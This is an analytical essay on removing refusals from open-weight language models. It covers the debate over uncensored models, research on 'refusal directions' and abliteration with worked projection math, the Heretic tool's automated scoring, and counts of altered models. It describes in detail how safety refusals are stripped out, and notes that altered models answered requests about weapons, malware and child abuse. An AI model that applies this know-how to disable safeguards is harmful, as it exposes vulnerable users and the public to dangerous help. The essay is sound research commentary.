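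Users, journalists and courts may hold companies to account regardless of their terms of service. One Hacker News user described companies' safeguards as "brand safety", meaning that no company wants news reports that its model supplied a recipe for explosives. A hobbyist publishing under a username has much less of a brand to protect, and may well believe that a disclaimer settles who is liable, although legally it doesn't.

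The comparison with dangerous objects doesn't fully support the conclusion. Many countries license gun owners, nearly all require drivers to pass a test, and some forbid shops to sell knives to children. Societies hold the user responsible but also place duties on the seller, who can be partly to blame for a crime someone else commits. The publisher of a model never meets the people who download it, but can expect a few out of many thousands to have bad intentions.

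### The critics' case

In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford asked an OpenAI model to explain why he was wrong and then to defend him. He wrote that his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". He concluded that both sides had some validity but that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct", and gave no further reasons.

Some of the objections GPT-4 wrote for Hartford are weak. One is that toasters, unlike AI, don't have far-reaching effects on society, but cars do. A better objection to his claim that every interest group deserves its own model is that the group could be an extremist faction. In its defence of Hartford, GPT-4 wrote that the police should deal with extremists and that the law should punish misuse without restricting the technology. That works best for crimes that the police can detect early or whose damage can be repaired. It works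 much less well for a bombing, because punishment comes too late for the victims.

Human critics have focused more on the number of altered models. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 of them, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) also describes thousands of altered models with millions of downloads. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in the problem. In tests by Alice and the Financial Times, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

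Download counts don't measure harm, since one person may download a model several times and most downloaders may never ask it anything dangerous. The evidence of actual misuse is largely anecdotal. For example, a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was advised to try Heretic. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on most users being dangerous. Nobody knows what share of downloads go to people who mean serious harm, but at a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred thousand, 13 million downloads would include 130 to such people.

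Defenders of uncensored models argue that criminals could find the same information elsewhere. This is reasonable for facts that appear in textbooks, but less convincing for a model that can collect scattered facts, adapt them to a person's circumstances and correct mistakes along the way. Hartford valued models because they can do more than a search engine, such as help write a novel, and this may also make them more useful to a criminal.

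Hunter told NPR that he was more worried about encouragement than information. The comparison with a knife doesn't answer this objection well, because a knife can't encourage its owner to do harm. Some altered models keep the cheerful manner of an ordinary assistant and tell the user that building a bomb is a great idea. Hunter asked people to imagine the effect on somebody who has no other social contact. The argument on the model cards also assumes that the user can take responsibility, which may not be true of a child or someone in a mental health crisis.

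When a Hacker News user pointed to suicides that chatbots had encouraged, others replied that those cases involved consumer products and had little to do with models that adults run on their own hardware. One suggested separate chatbots for children, with adults free to switch the restrictions off. Ordinary chatbots cause similar problems, and some parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves. Refusals therefore don't prevent every such case, though they may prevent some. Separate chatbots for children are a sensible idea, but they don't help a lonely adult, and an open-weight model can't check its user's age.

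The critics are worried about attacks, fraud, abuse and self-harm, and none of their objections gives a maker a reason to keep refusals of love scenes or political jokes. Hartford's arguments about culture and fiction mostly concern things the critics don't mention, so a selective release could give both sides much of what they want. They would still disagree about whether the owner has a right to an answer, whether a blank starting point is necessary, and whether Weidmann's fear of concentrated power is justified.

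### Where publishers and platforms draw a line

Hartford did set himself one limit by declining to train models on unethical answers. This fits his view of responsibility, because if he deletes a refusal, the user still has to make the harmful request, whereas he would have to put together a dataset of harmful answers himself. But this limits how he makes a model and doesn't preserve refusals on any particular subject.

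If a publisher kept refusals on only one subject, the obvious choice would be sexual content involving minors. Hartford defended erotic role-play partly because it is legal, and that defence doesn't cover sexual material about children, which some countries ban even in written fiction. A publisher who shared his views on adult erotica could therefore keep this refusal without contradicting them. The ownership argument is harder to reconcile with any exception. In the Financial Times tests, an altered model wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, so at least one release had no effective safeguard against such content.

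Platforms' own rules don't separate hazard refusals from contested ones either. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because the code has educational value and benefits security researchers. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed doesn't clearly fall under such a rule, since its maker can point to the novelists and security researchers who use it. When Weidmann spoke to NPR in May 2026, he was nonetheless preparing for stricter rules and working to keep Heretic available if the platforms began removing altered models.

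## The refusal direction: why one edit weakens many refusals at once

A maker who rejects all of Hartford's and Weidmann's arguments and wants to keep a model's refusals about weapons could still lose them by using abliteration, the standard method. Abliteration removes one direction from a model's internal activations, and many kinds of refusal depend on that direction to some extent. In the 2024 research behind the method, a single direction seemed to account for most refusals of harmful requests. Later work found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but that an edit aimed at one kind often weakens others.

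### One direction in 13 models

A model's activations are long lists of numbers, with a few thousand entries per list in a fairly small model. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the entries. Earlier researchers had found directions that correspond to recognisable properties, such as truthfulness, and had changed a model's answers by shifting its activations along them.

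In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that corresponds to refusal. When they erased it, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests too. Erasing a direction might stop refusals simply by damaging the model, but random damage is much less likely to explain why adding the same direction causes them.

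The direction is the difference between two averages:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

The first average is over the activations for prompts that the model refuses, and the second is over those for prompts that it answers. The prompts within each group differ in many ways, such as length and topic. Averaging cancels out most of these differences, and subtracting one average from the other cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, such as being requests in English. The result is the pattern that tends to distinguish the refused prompts from the answered ones.

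To remove the direction, researchers first scale r to a length of 1. They then replace each list of activations x with:

x − (x·r)r

The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for refused prompts and (1, −1) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt about explosives produces the activations (5, 5). Its dot product with r is 7, and subtracting 7 times r leaves (0.8, −0.6). A prompt about baking bread produces (1, 0). Its dot product is 0.6, and the subtraction leaves (0.64, −0.48). Both results have a dot product of zero with r, so later layers can't use this direction to treat the two prompts differently. A real model has thousands of other directions, so it can still tell explosives from bread and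 write fluently about either.

This subtraction happens while the model is running. Abliteration has much the same effect, but makes the change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model can add anything along r.

The edit is popular partly because it can leave the rest of a model nearly intact. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined OLMo-3, whose developer has published copies from many stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction barely resembled anything in the base model, so it was mostly a product of later training. The base model could already tell moral from immoral conduct, however, and removing the refusal direction only lowered the model's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 73%.

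However, the base model contained a weak forerunner of the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that found substantial refusal in base models. These findings make it less surprising that one of Hartford's Dolphin models still refused a drug request.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and his co-authors treated harmful requests as one group. Joad and colleagues divided refusals into 11 kinds and calculated a direction for each, using three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Several kinds involve safety or content policy, including help with crimes, hate speech, potentially inappropriate topics and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Others have nothing to do with danger, such as when a user asks the model to transcribe a recording it can't hear,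 asks an unanswerable question, leaves out necessary information, or treats the model as a person with a body and a childhood.

The team compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. When they recalculated a direction from different prompts of the same kind, the two versions had an average cosine of at least 0.95. The differences between kinds are therefore much larger than the measurement noise.

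The directions seem to track the reason for refusing at least as much as the subject of the prompt. When a language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, politics and law turned up in all 11 kinds. The researchers also rewrote safety prompts to keep the subject but invite the reply that an AI lacks the necessary abilities. Strengthening the direction calculated from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that gave this reason from 6 in 50 to 26 in 50. Four of the six rewritings had some effect. This is unhelpful for someone who wants to separate refusals about erotica from refusals about weapons, because a model may decline both with the same sentence about harmful content.

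Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction in turn and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before the change, it refused half of each group. In one model, strengthening any of the 11 directions led it to refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The other two models gave similar results, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect. The researchers compare this shared effect to a single control knob. At moderate strengths the directions were easier to tell apart, and those from safety prompts took effect at lower strengths than the others.

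The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model with the general safety direction strengthened replied that stealing is illegal and immoral. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal from anyone. With the direction from incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand the question.

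Removing a direction gave a less uniform result. The researchers removed one direction calculated from safety prompts, then tested 47 prompts of each kind. The results are clearest for the model whose refusals they had used to choose the test prompts, because it had refused all of them before the edit. Afterwards it refused none of the requests for help with crimes, for hate speech or on inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% of the unanswerable ones.

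Joad and his co-authors reasonably take these remaining refusals as evidence that refusing an unanswerable question involves more than the safety direction. But the edit still removed more than half of the refusals of unanswerable questions, although it came from safety prompts and wasn't intended to affect them. The size of this spillover is uncertain. On another set of prompts for the same model, even the most effective removal undid at most 41% of the refusals unrelated to safety.

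Some of these losses would make the model worse for everyone. Hartford's phrase filter deleted a useful request for a missing text, and an edit to the refusal direction may similarly make a model less likely to ask for missing information.

### What the cosines predict

If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one from the other leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the second direction's length. Based on geometry alone, most refusals associated with the second direction should survive.

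The cosine varies widely between pairs of directions. The table lists the cosines that Joad and colleagues measured in one model between the direction for help with crimes and six others. The last column shows the formula's result for each pair.

| Kind of refusal compared with help with crimes | Cosine | Length left after removing the crime direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 40% |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 59% |
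| Unqualified professional advice | 0.80 | 61% |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.57 | 82% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 88% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 92% |

Among these categories, potentially inappropriate topics are the closest match to contested refusals, and help with crimes is the closest match to hazard refusals. The cosine between their directions is 0.81, well above the typical value. Removing one direction would shorten the other by about two-fifths, so geometry alone predicts that removing one kind of refusal would considerably weaken the other. This is the pair that matters most to selective removal. The match is rough, however, because many of the crimes are less serious than weapons, and a direction for erotica alone might lie further from the cr
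ime direction.

The angle between directions doesn't explain as well why refusals of incomplete requests fell by 66%. In the same model, the general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests, so removing it would leave 99% of that direction's length. The researchers may have used a somewhat different safety direction in the removal test, but it would have to be very different for the angle to explain such a large fall.

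### The shared core

One edit probably weakens many refusals because different kinds of refusal share some of the model's internal mechanisms. Researchers look for these shared mechanisms with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and researchers can often guess what one represents from the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature might respond to requests for harassment and another to requests to transcribe audio.

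Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for refused prompts than for answered ones. They did this separately for each of the 11 kinds of refusal and kept the top 1,000 features each time. Nearly 900 features were on all 11 lists. The rest were specific to one or a few kinds, such as curt replies saying that the model doesn't understand, or legal disclaimers attached to advice.

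The evidence that a shared core exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because an overlap of almost 90% probably overstates how much is shared. A list of 1,000 features is long enough to include many that have little influence on the answer. The researchers also compared ten of the 11 kinds with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that was unusually inactive for that pool could appear on all ten lists.

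A simplified calculation shows how a shared core can cause more spillover than the angle suggests. Suppose that every kind of refused request adds two parts of equal length to the activations, one shared by all kinds and one specific to that kind. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, the directions for any two kinds have a cosine of 0.5.

Removing the direction for fraud also shortens the pattern for a hate speech request to 87% of its original length, as before. The part specific to hate speech is unchanged, but the shared part shrinks to half its original size. If the model uses only the shared part to decide whether to refuse, it now has half the usual signal, and some refusals will fail even though most of the hate speech direction remains.

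The effect is greater if the direction comes from a mixture of kinds. In an equal mixture of 11 kinds, the specific parts mostly average out, leaving the shared part. Removing that direction removes the entire shared part from every kind in the mixture. The hate speech pattern would keep about two-thirds of its length but lose all of the part that leads to a refusal.

Real models are more complicated than this, but an experiment on two other chat models supports the main assumption. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in one model and ten in the other appeared in every category, while the rest appeared in only some. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusal more than suppressing a category's own features did, even for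 requests in that category. In one model, suppressing only the category's own features had little effect.

The team also found evidence that features for particular harms respond first and then activate the common refusal features. In their example, which compares requests for the steps to build a bomb and a cake, the harm features tend to respond to the word "bomb". When the researchers suppressed these features, activity in the refusal features fell by about half. Suppressing random features reduced it much less, by 5% in one model and 19% in the other.

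If refusal works this way, a model has separate signals for bombs, drugs and fraud, but they all feed into the same small group of features. Editing that group weakens all the refusals that depend on it. To keep only some refusals, a maker would have to edit the earlier signals, where the categories are still separate, and Yeo's results suggest that this is harder. The seven categories were all types of harm, so the experiment is better evidence about separating one hazard from another than about separating hazards from erotica.

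The specific features are not neatly organised by subject either. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features from the prompts that activated them most. It described one feature as responding to requests with missing input when given prompts of every kind, but to requests for malware and for publishing people's private information when given only prompts about crime. These descriptions are GPT-4's guesses, but switching off that feature to stop one kind of refusal could easily affect the other.

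### Harm, morality and refusal

The shared core might represent the decision to refuse, or it might represent the harm that leads to that decision. Arditi and his co-authors left this open, and allowed that their direction could stand for "harm" or "danger". One reason for the uncertainty is that they computed the direction by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones. A chat model refuses most of the harmful instructions and answers most of the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, and the direction could reflect either.

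To separate refusal from harmfulness, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual one, so the usual direction seems to depend heavily on the difference between harmful and harmless requests. However, they found the direction for mistaken refusals less stable.

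Reblitz-Richardson studied the same question in September 2026 with four open-weight models from different developers. The main experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal activity from one request to the other, then measured how far this moved the model towards refusing and how far it shifted the model's moral judgement. The experiment copied activity only along directions that represent moral content, starting with one direction and increasing to 16.

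In OLMo-3, copying one direction of the moral content reproduced 5% of the effect that copying everything had on judgement, and copying 16 directions reproduced 66%. The effect on refusal stopped growing after the first few directions and ended at 24%, about the same as the effect of a single direction for harm. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a fairly simple representation of harm and not on most of what the model can represent about right and wrong.

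Refusal in GPT-OSS was also associated with perceived harm, but Reblitz-Richardson had only correlational evidence for that model. In Llama 3.1, refusal responded to moral content about as broadly as moral judgement did. Removing its refusal direction also reduced its accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%, so the edit is not equally harmless in every model. Qwen 2.5 fell in between, and the data did not show which pattern it followed.

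This is limited evidence for a general rule. The main result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The models also differ in size, training and design, so it is impossible to say why Llama differs from OLMo.

Still, the OLMo result would help explain why abliteration removes so many kinds of refusal at once. Developers who train a model to refuse both explosives and explicit love scenes may teach it to treat both as harmful. If the model's decision to refuse depends mainly on a single representation of harm, the difference between a request that might kill somebody and one that might embarrass somebody may have little effect on it. Nobody has shown this for erotica, and Llama's broader response to moral content is a reason not to assume that it holds in every model.

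### Removing one kind and keeping another

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides the best evidence here that an edit can weaken one kind of refusal and spare another. Khindkar and Povarova worked with Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They compared harmful requests, such as asking how to counterfeit money, with requests about the model itself, such as asking it to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation starts.

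One experiment switched off a few hundred features instead of removing a single direction. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active for one kind of request, either harmful requests or requests about the model, than for ordinary questions. Before the edit, the model refused every request of both kinds and none of the ordinary questions. Switching off the features linked to harm reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55%, while refusals of requests about the model stayed at 100%. Switching off the features linked to requests about the model reduced refusals of those requests to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Switching off random features changed nothing.

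The separation worked in both directions, so it is hard to explain by saying that one kind of refusal is more fragile. The researchers also ran the edit in reverse, turning features up while the model answered 50 harmless questions. Turning up the features linked to harm made it refuse eight of them, including a request for instructions for learning Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Turning up the features linked to the model itself led to seven refusals, in which the model explained that a language model can't personally learn a language. Turning up random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts.

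However, each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. A refusal rate of 55% on 20 prompts means 11 refusals, and a different set of 20 could easily give a noticeably different rate. The experiment also covers only one model family. The researchers repeated a related test on a smaller Gemma model, with similar but weaker results, but did not test models from other developers.

Khindkar and Povarova also counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. Joad and his co-authors had checked that kind of method on another set of answers, and it agreed with human judgement 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a trained classifier. When a language model instead judged the answers Khindkar and Povarova's edited model gave to harmful requests, 70% were still formal refusals, 5% avoided the subject, and only 25% did neither. The average score for how far the model complied rose by 0.85 on a scale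 from 0 to 5.

The change was even smaller for requests about the model itself. Formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but answers that avoided the subject rose from 35% to 50%. The compliance score rose by 0.20, which is too little to distinguish from no change. So most of the apparent fall from 100% to 35% was a change in wording. A user who asked for the system prompt might no longer be told "I cannot share that", but usually still wouldn't get the prompt.

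The separation also depended on where in the model the researchers made the edit. When they switched off harm-related features close to the model's output, the compliance score for requests about the model rose too. Many of the features at that stage concern the wording of refusals, such as apologies and warnings, which different kinds of refusal share. Edits earlier in the model caused less of this spillover.

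For someone who wants a selective release, the main problem is the experiment's choice of categories. Khindkar and Povarova's two directions had a cosine of 0.25. In the same model, the directions for crime and inappropriate topics had a cosine of 0.81, although Joad's team calculated theirs differently. Requests for counterfeit money and requests for a system prompt are easy to tell apart, and the reasons for declining them are very different. The experiment shows that refusal can be divided, but not that the same edit could separate requests for a love scene from requests for a household explosive.

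### The model or the examples

Abliteration may weaken many kinds of refusal at once because of how models refuse, or because of the prompts people use to find the direction. These prompts form a contrast set of refused or harmful requests and answered or harmless ones. If a maker puts requests about bombs, fraud, hate speech and pornography together on the refused side, the calculated direction will mostly reflect what those requests have in common, even if the maker cared about only one of those topics.

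The choice of examples matters. In one model that Joad and colleagues tested, removing a direction undid between 0% and 81% of refusals, depending on the contrast set. Two of those sets came from the same public collection of safety prompts, yet removing the directions derived from them undid 2% and 76% of refusals. A difference between two averages shows what distinguishes two groups of prompts, but that difference may not affect whether the model refuses.

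People therefore usually calculate several candidate directions and test which one works. This step can also make the result less selective. If the test only counts how many refusals disappear, a direction that affects every kind of refusal will score higher than one that affects only refusals to write erotica. A maker may choose the least selective edit without intending to. Automated tools such as Heretic, which count refusals without sorting them, automate the same selection and make it much faster.

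Someone who objected only to refusals of erotica could put only erotica on the refused side of the contrast set, but this may not remove even those refusals. In the closest test of this idea, on the model where results ranged from 0% to 81%, none of the 11 directions from a single kind of refusal undid more than about 14% of refusals overall. The direction from inappropriate topics undid about 1%, so it can hardly have removed most of the refusals it came from. This result also shows the limits of the simplified calculation with shared and specific parts, which predicts that removing a kind's own direction should at least stop that kind of refusal.

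In another model, some of the narrow sets did work but produced broad edits, so the maker could have chosen the examples carefully and still weakened other refusals. The direction from requests for help with crimes undid 57% of refusals across seven kinds that involve safety or content policy, and 30% across the four kinds that don't. Crime was only one of the seven, so most of the refusals it undid must have been of kinds that were not in the contrast set.

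One could also compare refused requests for erotica directly with refused requests about weapons. The resulting direction would distinguish the two subjects but omit the shared part that leads to refusal, because subtracting one group from the other would cancel it out. In the simplified calculation, removing this direction would leave the shared part unchanged. The model would still refuse both kinds of request, but it would be less able to distinguish the two subjects.

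When refusals have very different reasons, one edit probably weakens them together in large part because the method is imprecise. Khindkar and Povarova weakened refusals of harmful requests without affecting those about the model itself, and a more careful edit might also preserve useful replies, such as a request for missing text. For contested and hazard refusals, the model itself seems to be more of the cause. The closest equivalents in the research have similar directions and share features, and in at least one model a single internal representation of harm strongly influences whether it refuses. The evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the categories more.

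This doesn't rule out selective removal, but a maker can't achieve it just by choosing better examples and running the usual edit. The maker would need a method that acts before the different kinds of refusal merge, or one that trains the model to keep them separate. Researchers have begun to build methods for this purpose.

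## Heretic: automated removal scored by a single refusal count

Few makers use experimental methods that might separate one kind of refusal from another. Since late 2025, many have used Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. The user chooses a model, and the program tests many versions of the edit to look for the best one. 10a Labs says that makers needed working knowledge of a model's internals before Heretic was released. According to its GitHub page, Heretic's users don't need that knowledge.

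Because no person guides the search, the result depends heavily on how the program decides which edit is best.

### What the program measures

Heretic searches for an edit that tries to minimize both the number of test requests the model still refuses and how much its responses to harmless requests change. A stronger edit tends to remove more refusals but also change the responses to harmless requests more.

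The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word:

D = Σ p(word) × ln(p(word) / q(word))

Here p is the original model's probability for a word and q is the edited model's. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a question about photosynthesis with "Plants" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the edited model begins with "Plants" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. Two models with identical probabilities have a divergence of zero.

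Heretic's page compares one of its edits with two made by hand on the same model. The original model refused 97 of 100 test requests, and each edited version refused 3. Heretic's edit had a divergence of 0.16, against 0.45 and 1.04 for the others. Here, automation reduced the effort and the side effects but didn't remove any more refusals. The comparison covers only one model, and Heretic's developer published it. Low divergence is also an imperfect sign that a model still works well. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that low divergence did not limit how much ability an edited model lost.

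Heretic's penalty for changing the model doesn't protect refusals about weapons, because the program measures the change only on harmless requests. For a request about explosives, it records only whether the model refused, and it counts a refusal against the edit.

### Three refusals against eight

A hypothetical test has 100 requests, all of which the original model refuses. Eight ask for help with weapons and 92 ask for harmless fiction. Edit A leaves three refusals, all of fiction requests, while Edit B leaves eight, all of weapons requests. Both edits change the model's other behaviour equally.

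A maker who objects only to contested refusals would want edit B, which answers every request for fiction and refuses every request about weapons. But the program gives A the better score because it counts three refusals for A and eight for B, even though those eight are the ones this maker would most like to keep.

A selective score would need a second set of requests, which the model must continue to refuse. It would also need a weight to balance the two goals. One simple version is:

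score = c + w × h

In this formula, c is the number of contested requests the model still refuses, h is the number of hazardous requests it now answers, and w is the weight. A lower score is better. The table adds edit C, which keeps all the weapons refusals but leaves 20 refusals of fiction.

| Edit | Fiction refused | Weapons requests answered | Plain refusal count | Selective score, w = 1 | Selective score, w = 3 |
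|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 27 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 28 | 20 | 20 |

Edit B ranks first under either selective score, but the search may never find an edit like B, because removing one kind of refusal often weakens the others. If it finds only A and C, C ranks above A when the weight w is greater than 17/8, or just over 2. Someone therefore has to decide how many refused stories count as much as one answered request about weapons, and a novelist and a school would probably choose very different numbers.

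Leaving the weapons requests out of the test would be easier, but it wouldn't protect those refusals. The program would stop rewarding edits for removing them, but it still wouldn't penalise an edit that removed them by accident. The maker would see a low count of refused story requests and wouldn't know what had happened to the other refusals.

A refusal count also doesn't show which subjects a model still refuses. Each edited version on Heretic's page had three refusals left, but the page doesn't give their subjects. They could all be about weapons in one version and all about fiction in another, and the published result would be the same.

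The program finds refusals by searching replies for typical phrases, as Hartford's filter did, so it makes similar mistakes. Young found that such refusal counts agreed on average with the judgements of a separate classifier, but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points on individual models, which is more than the gap between A and B. A better classifier would fix some of these mistakes, but the program would still rank A above B even if it identified every refusal correctly.

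### Why the default has no list of refusals to keep

A default setting has to suit people who want different things. If Heretic came with a list of requests that every edited model must refuse, its developers would have to write the list and defend it. A police force simulating attacks would object to the entries on weapons, and a security researcher would object to those on malware. Weidmann objected to a few companies making such decisions for everyone, and with a built-in list he would have made them for all of Heretic's users.

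The list would also break the promise on Heretic's website that altered models will always follow instructions. Someone with that aim considers a refusal about explosives as much a fault as a refusal about erotica, so a single count measures their success quite well.

There are also practical reasons not to search selectively. Heretic's description of its method divides the example requests only into "harmful" and "harmless", which is enough to find a refusal direction. A selective search would also need subject labels within the harmful group, and enough examples of each subject to tell a real difference from chance. Users would have to choose a weight as well. That choice has no correct answer, which is a good reason to leave it out of a program advertised as fully automatic.

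Users can change many of Heretic's settings, so they aren't limited to the kind of model the default produces. But people who choose an automatic program because they don't understand a model's internals are unlikely to design their own scoring system. Nobody appears to have counted how many users have tried to.

### How many models Heretic has added

The best figures on Heretic's effect come from the study 10a Labs published in September 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for terms associated with uncensored models, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 makers already known to be prolific. They found 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026, then used GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, to sort them by type.

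It rejected about 30% of the search results as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, and a smaller number of merged models and datasets.

GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. They also counted pages on Hugging Face, not distinct sets of weights, and didn't cover other hosting sites or private collections. The total could easily be wrong by several hundred. The trend is more reliable if the errors were similar throughout the period.

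Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month, nearly four times as many, in the four and a half months after it. The study found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Heretic's share was 54% in early 2026.

The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, with about 29 new makers a month before Heretic's release and about 92 a month after it. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods, even though Heretic's users had much less time to publish a second.

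Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If it produced about 54% of the 338 models a month, other methods produced around 155, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabeled Heretic models, since the study couldn't identify the tool behind many of the originals. But production may already have been rising, which a 22-month average wouldn't show. Heretic's models may also be easier to find, because their makers often put the tool's name in the title.

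In May 2026, Michigan Public carried an NPR piece reporting over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. That looks inconsistent with 10a Labs' count of 3,471, which is far lower even though it also includes fine-tunes.

Copies most likely explain the difference. NPR doesn't say whether its figure includes them, but 10a Labs found more than two copies for every original, and a search of the site for abliterated models would normally return both. The 10a Labs study counted 11,635 originals and copies together, more than enough to include 6,000 abliterated models. NPR's count is also about two months more recent, but at 338 originals a month that would add only around 700. The count of originals is the better guide to how many times somebody decided which refusals to remove, because a person who compresses a model usually makes no such decision.

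### What people test after release

Makers and users often test a finished model, but usually to check whether it has become less capable. One user compared the original Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with an abliterated version that had about 216,000 downloads. That version's publisher described the method as a crude proof of concept, so the comparison tests a popular edit rather than the best one available.

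The user ran two standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine. The original answered 84.44% correctly and the abliterated version 83.78%, a difference that could be due to chance. TruthfulQA consists of questions whose popular answers are wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The abliterated version's score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% on one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% on the other.

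The second result is more worrying for ordinary users, who might get more false health advice from a model they chose for writing fiction. Arditi and his co-authors also found that abliteration affected TruthfulQA scores more than scores on other tests. The edit may make a model more agreeable and so more likely to repeat a popular belief, but the comparison can't show this. It also can't show whether the effects come from abliteration in general or from a crude version of it. Testing that would require a more careful edit of the same model.

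Neither test included requests for a love scene or a weapon, so a version that had kept every hazard refusal could have received the same scores as one that had lost them all. The tests were a sensible way to measure how much the edit reduced quality, but they would not help someone choosing a model find out which refusals remained.

According to Heretic's page, automated tests are no substitute for human evaluation, and the page quotes three satisfied users. One praises a model for using the "exact uncensored words" the user expected, and another is pleased that a model answers prompts the original would normally reject. These comments give more information about style than a refusal count does, but none of the users mentions a refusal they were glad to keep.

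### Total removal before Heretic

Makers were removing hazard refusals and contested refusals together before Heretic existed, although its score rewards doing so and more than half of the new originals in early 2026 came from it. Hartford deleted both kinds of refusal from his training data in 2023. The two handmade edits on Heretic's page left as few refusals as the automatic one. Sokhansanj's survey, which appeared in September 2025, before Heretic's release, found that modified models answered most unsafe requests. 10a Labs notes that it had already profiled 8,608 uncensored models.

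Heretic therefore can't be the original cause. The reuse of tools in general is a more plausible one, because makers were reusing one another's tools long before 2025. Anyone who reused the Vicuna script behind Hartford's filter removed both kinds of refusal without having to decide that a model should help with explosives. Far more people adopt a similar choice when they use Heretic.

Heretic also increased the effort of selective removal relative to total removal. When every method required expertise, keeping the weapons refusals added some work to an already difficult job. Now total removal takes almost no work, while selective removal still requires labelled requests, a weight and a way to check the result. A maker with a strong preference for keeping those refusals might still do all this, but one with only a slight preference will probably accept the default.

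If the default were the main reason, changing it should change what people publish. A good test would be a version of Heretic that kept weapons refusals unless the user switched this off. If most makers left the setting alone, that would suggest their current releases remove these refusals more for convenience than because the makers object to them. If most switched it off, that would suggest they wanted the refusals removed anyway. The production figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would be the same in both cases.

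## Dolphin and Venice: what users ask for and how one release serves them

Makers may also remove every refusal because their users object to different ones. Venice.ai is a useful example because it has paying customers to please. Erik Voorhees launched the service in 2024 as a private chatbot with few restrictions. The company later commissioned a model from the creator of Dolphin, the series of uncensored models that Hartford started. The result, Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, came out in July 2025. 10a Labs reports that its maker used both fine-tuning and abliteration to alter an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

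Dolphin describes the project's goal as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". Venice made the model the default for all its users. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in August 2025 that anyone could send 25 text prompts a day for free without an account, while $18 a month bought unlimited use and a wider choice of models. Some people presumably came for erotica or blunt political opinions, and others for a chatbot that kept no record of their questions, but they all got the same model unless they switched.

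### A refusal rate as a selling point

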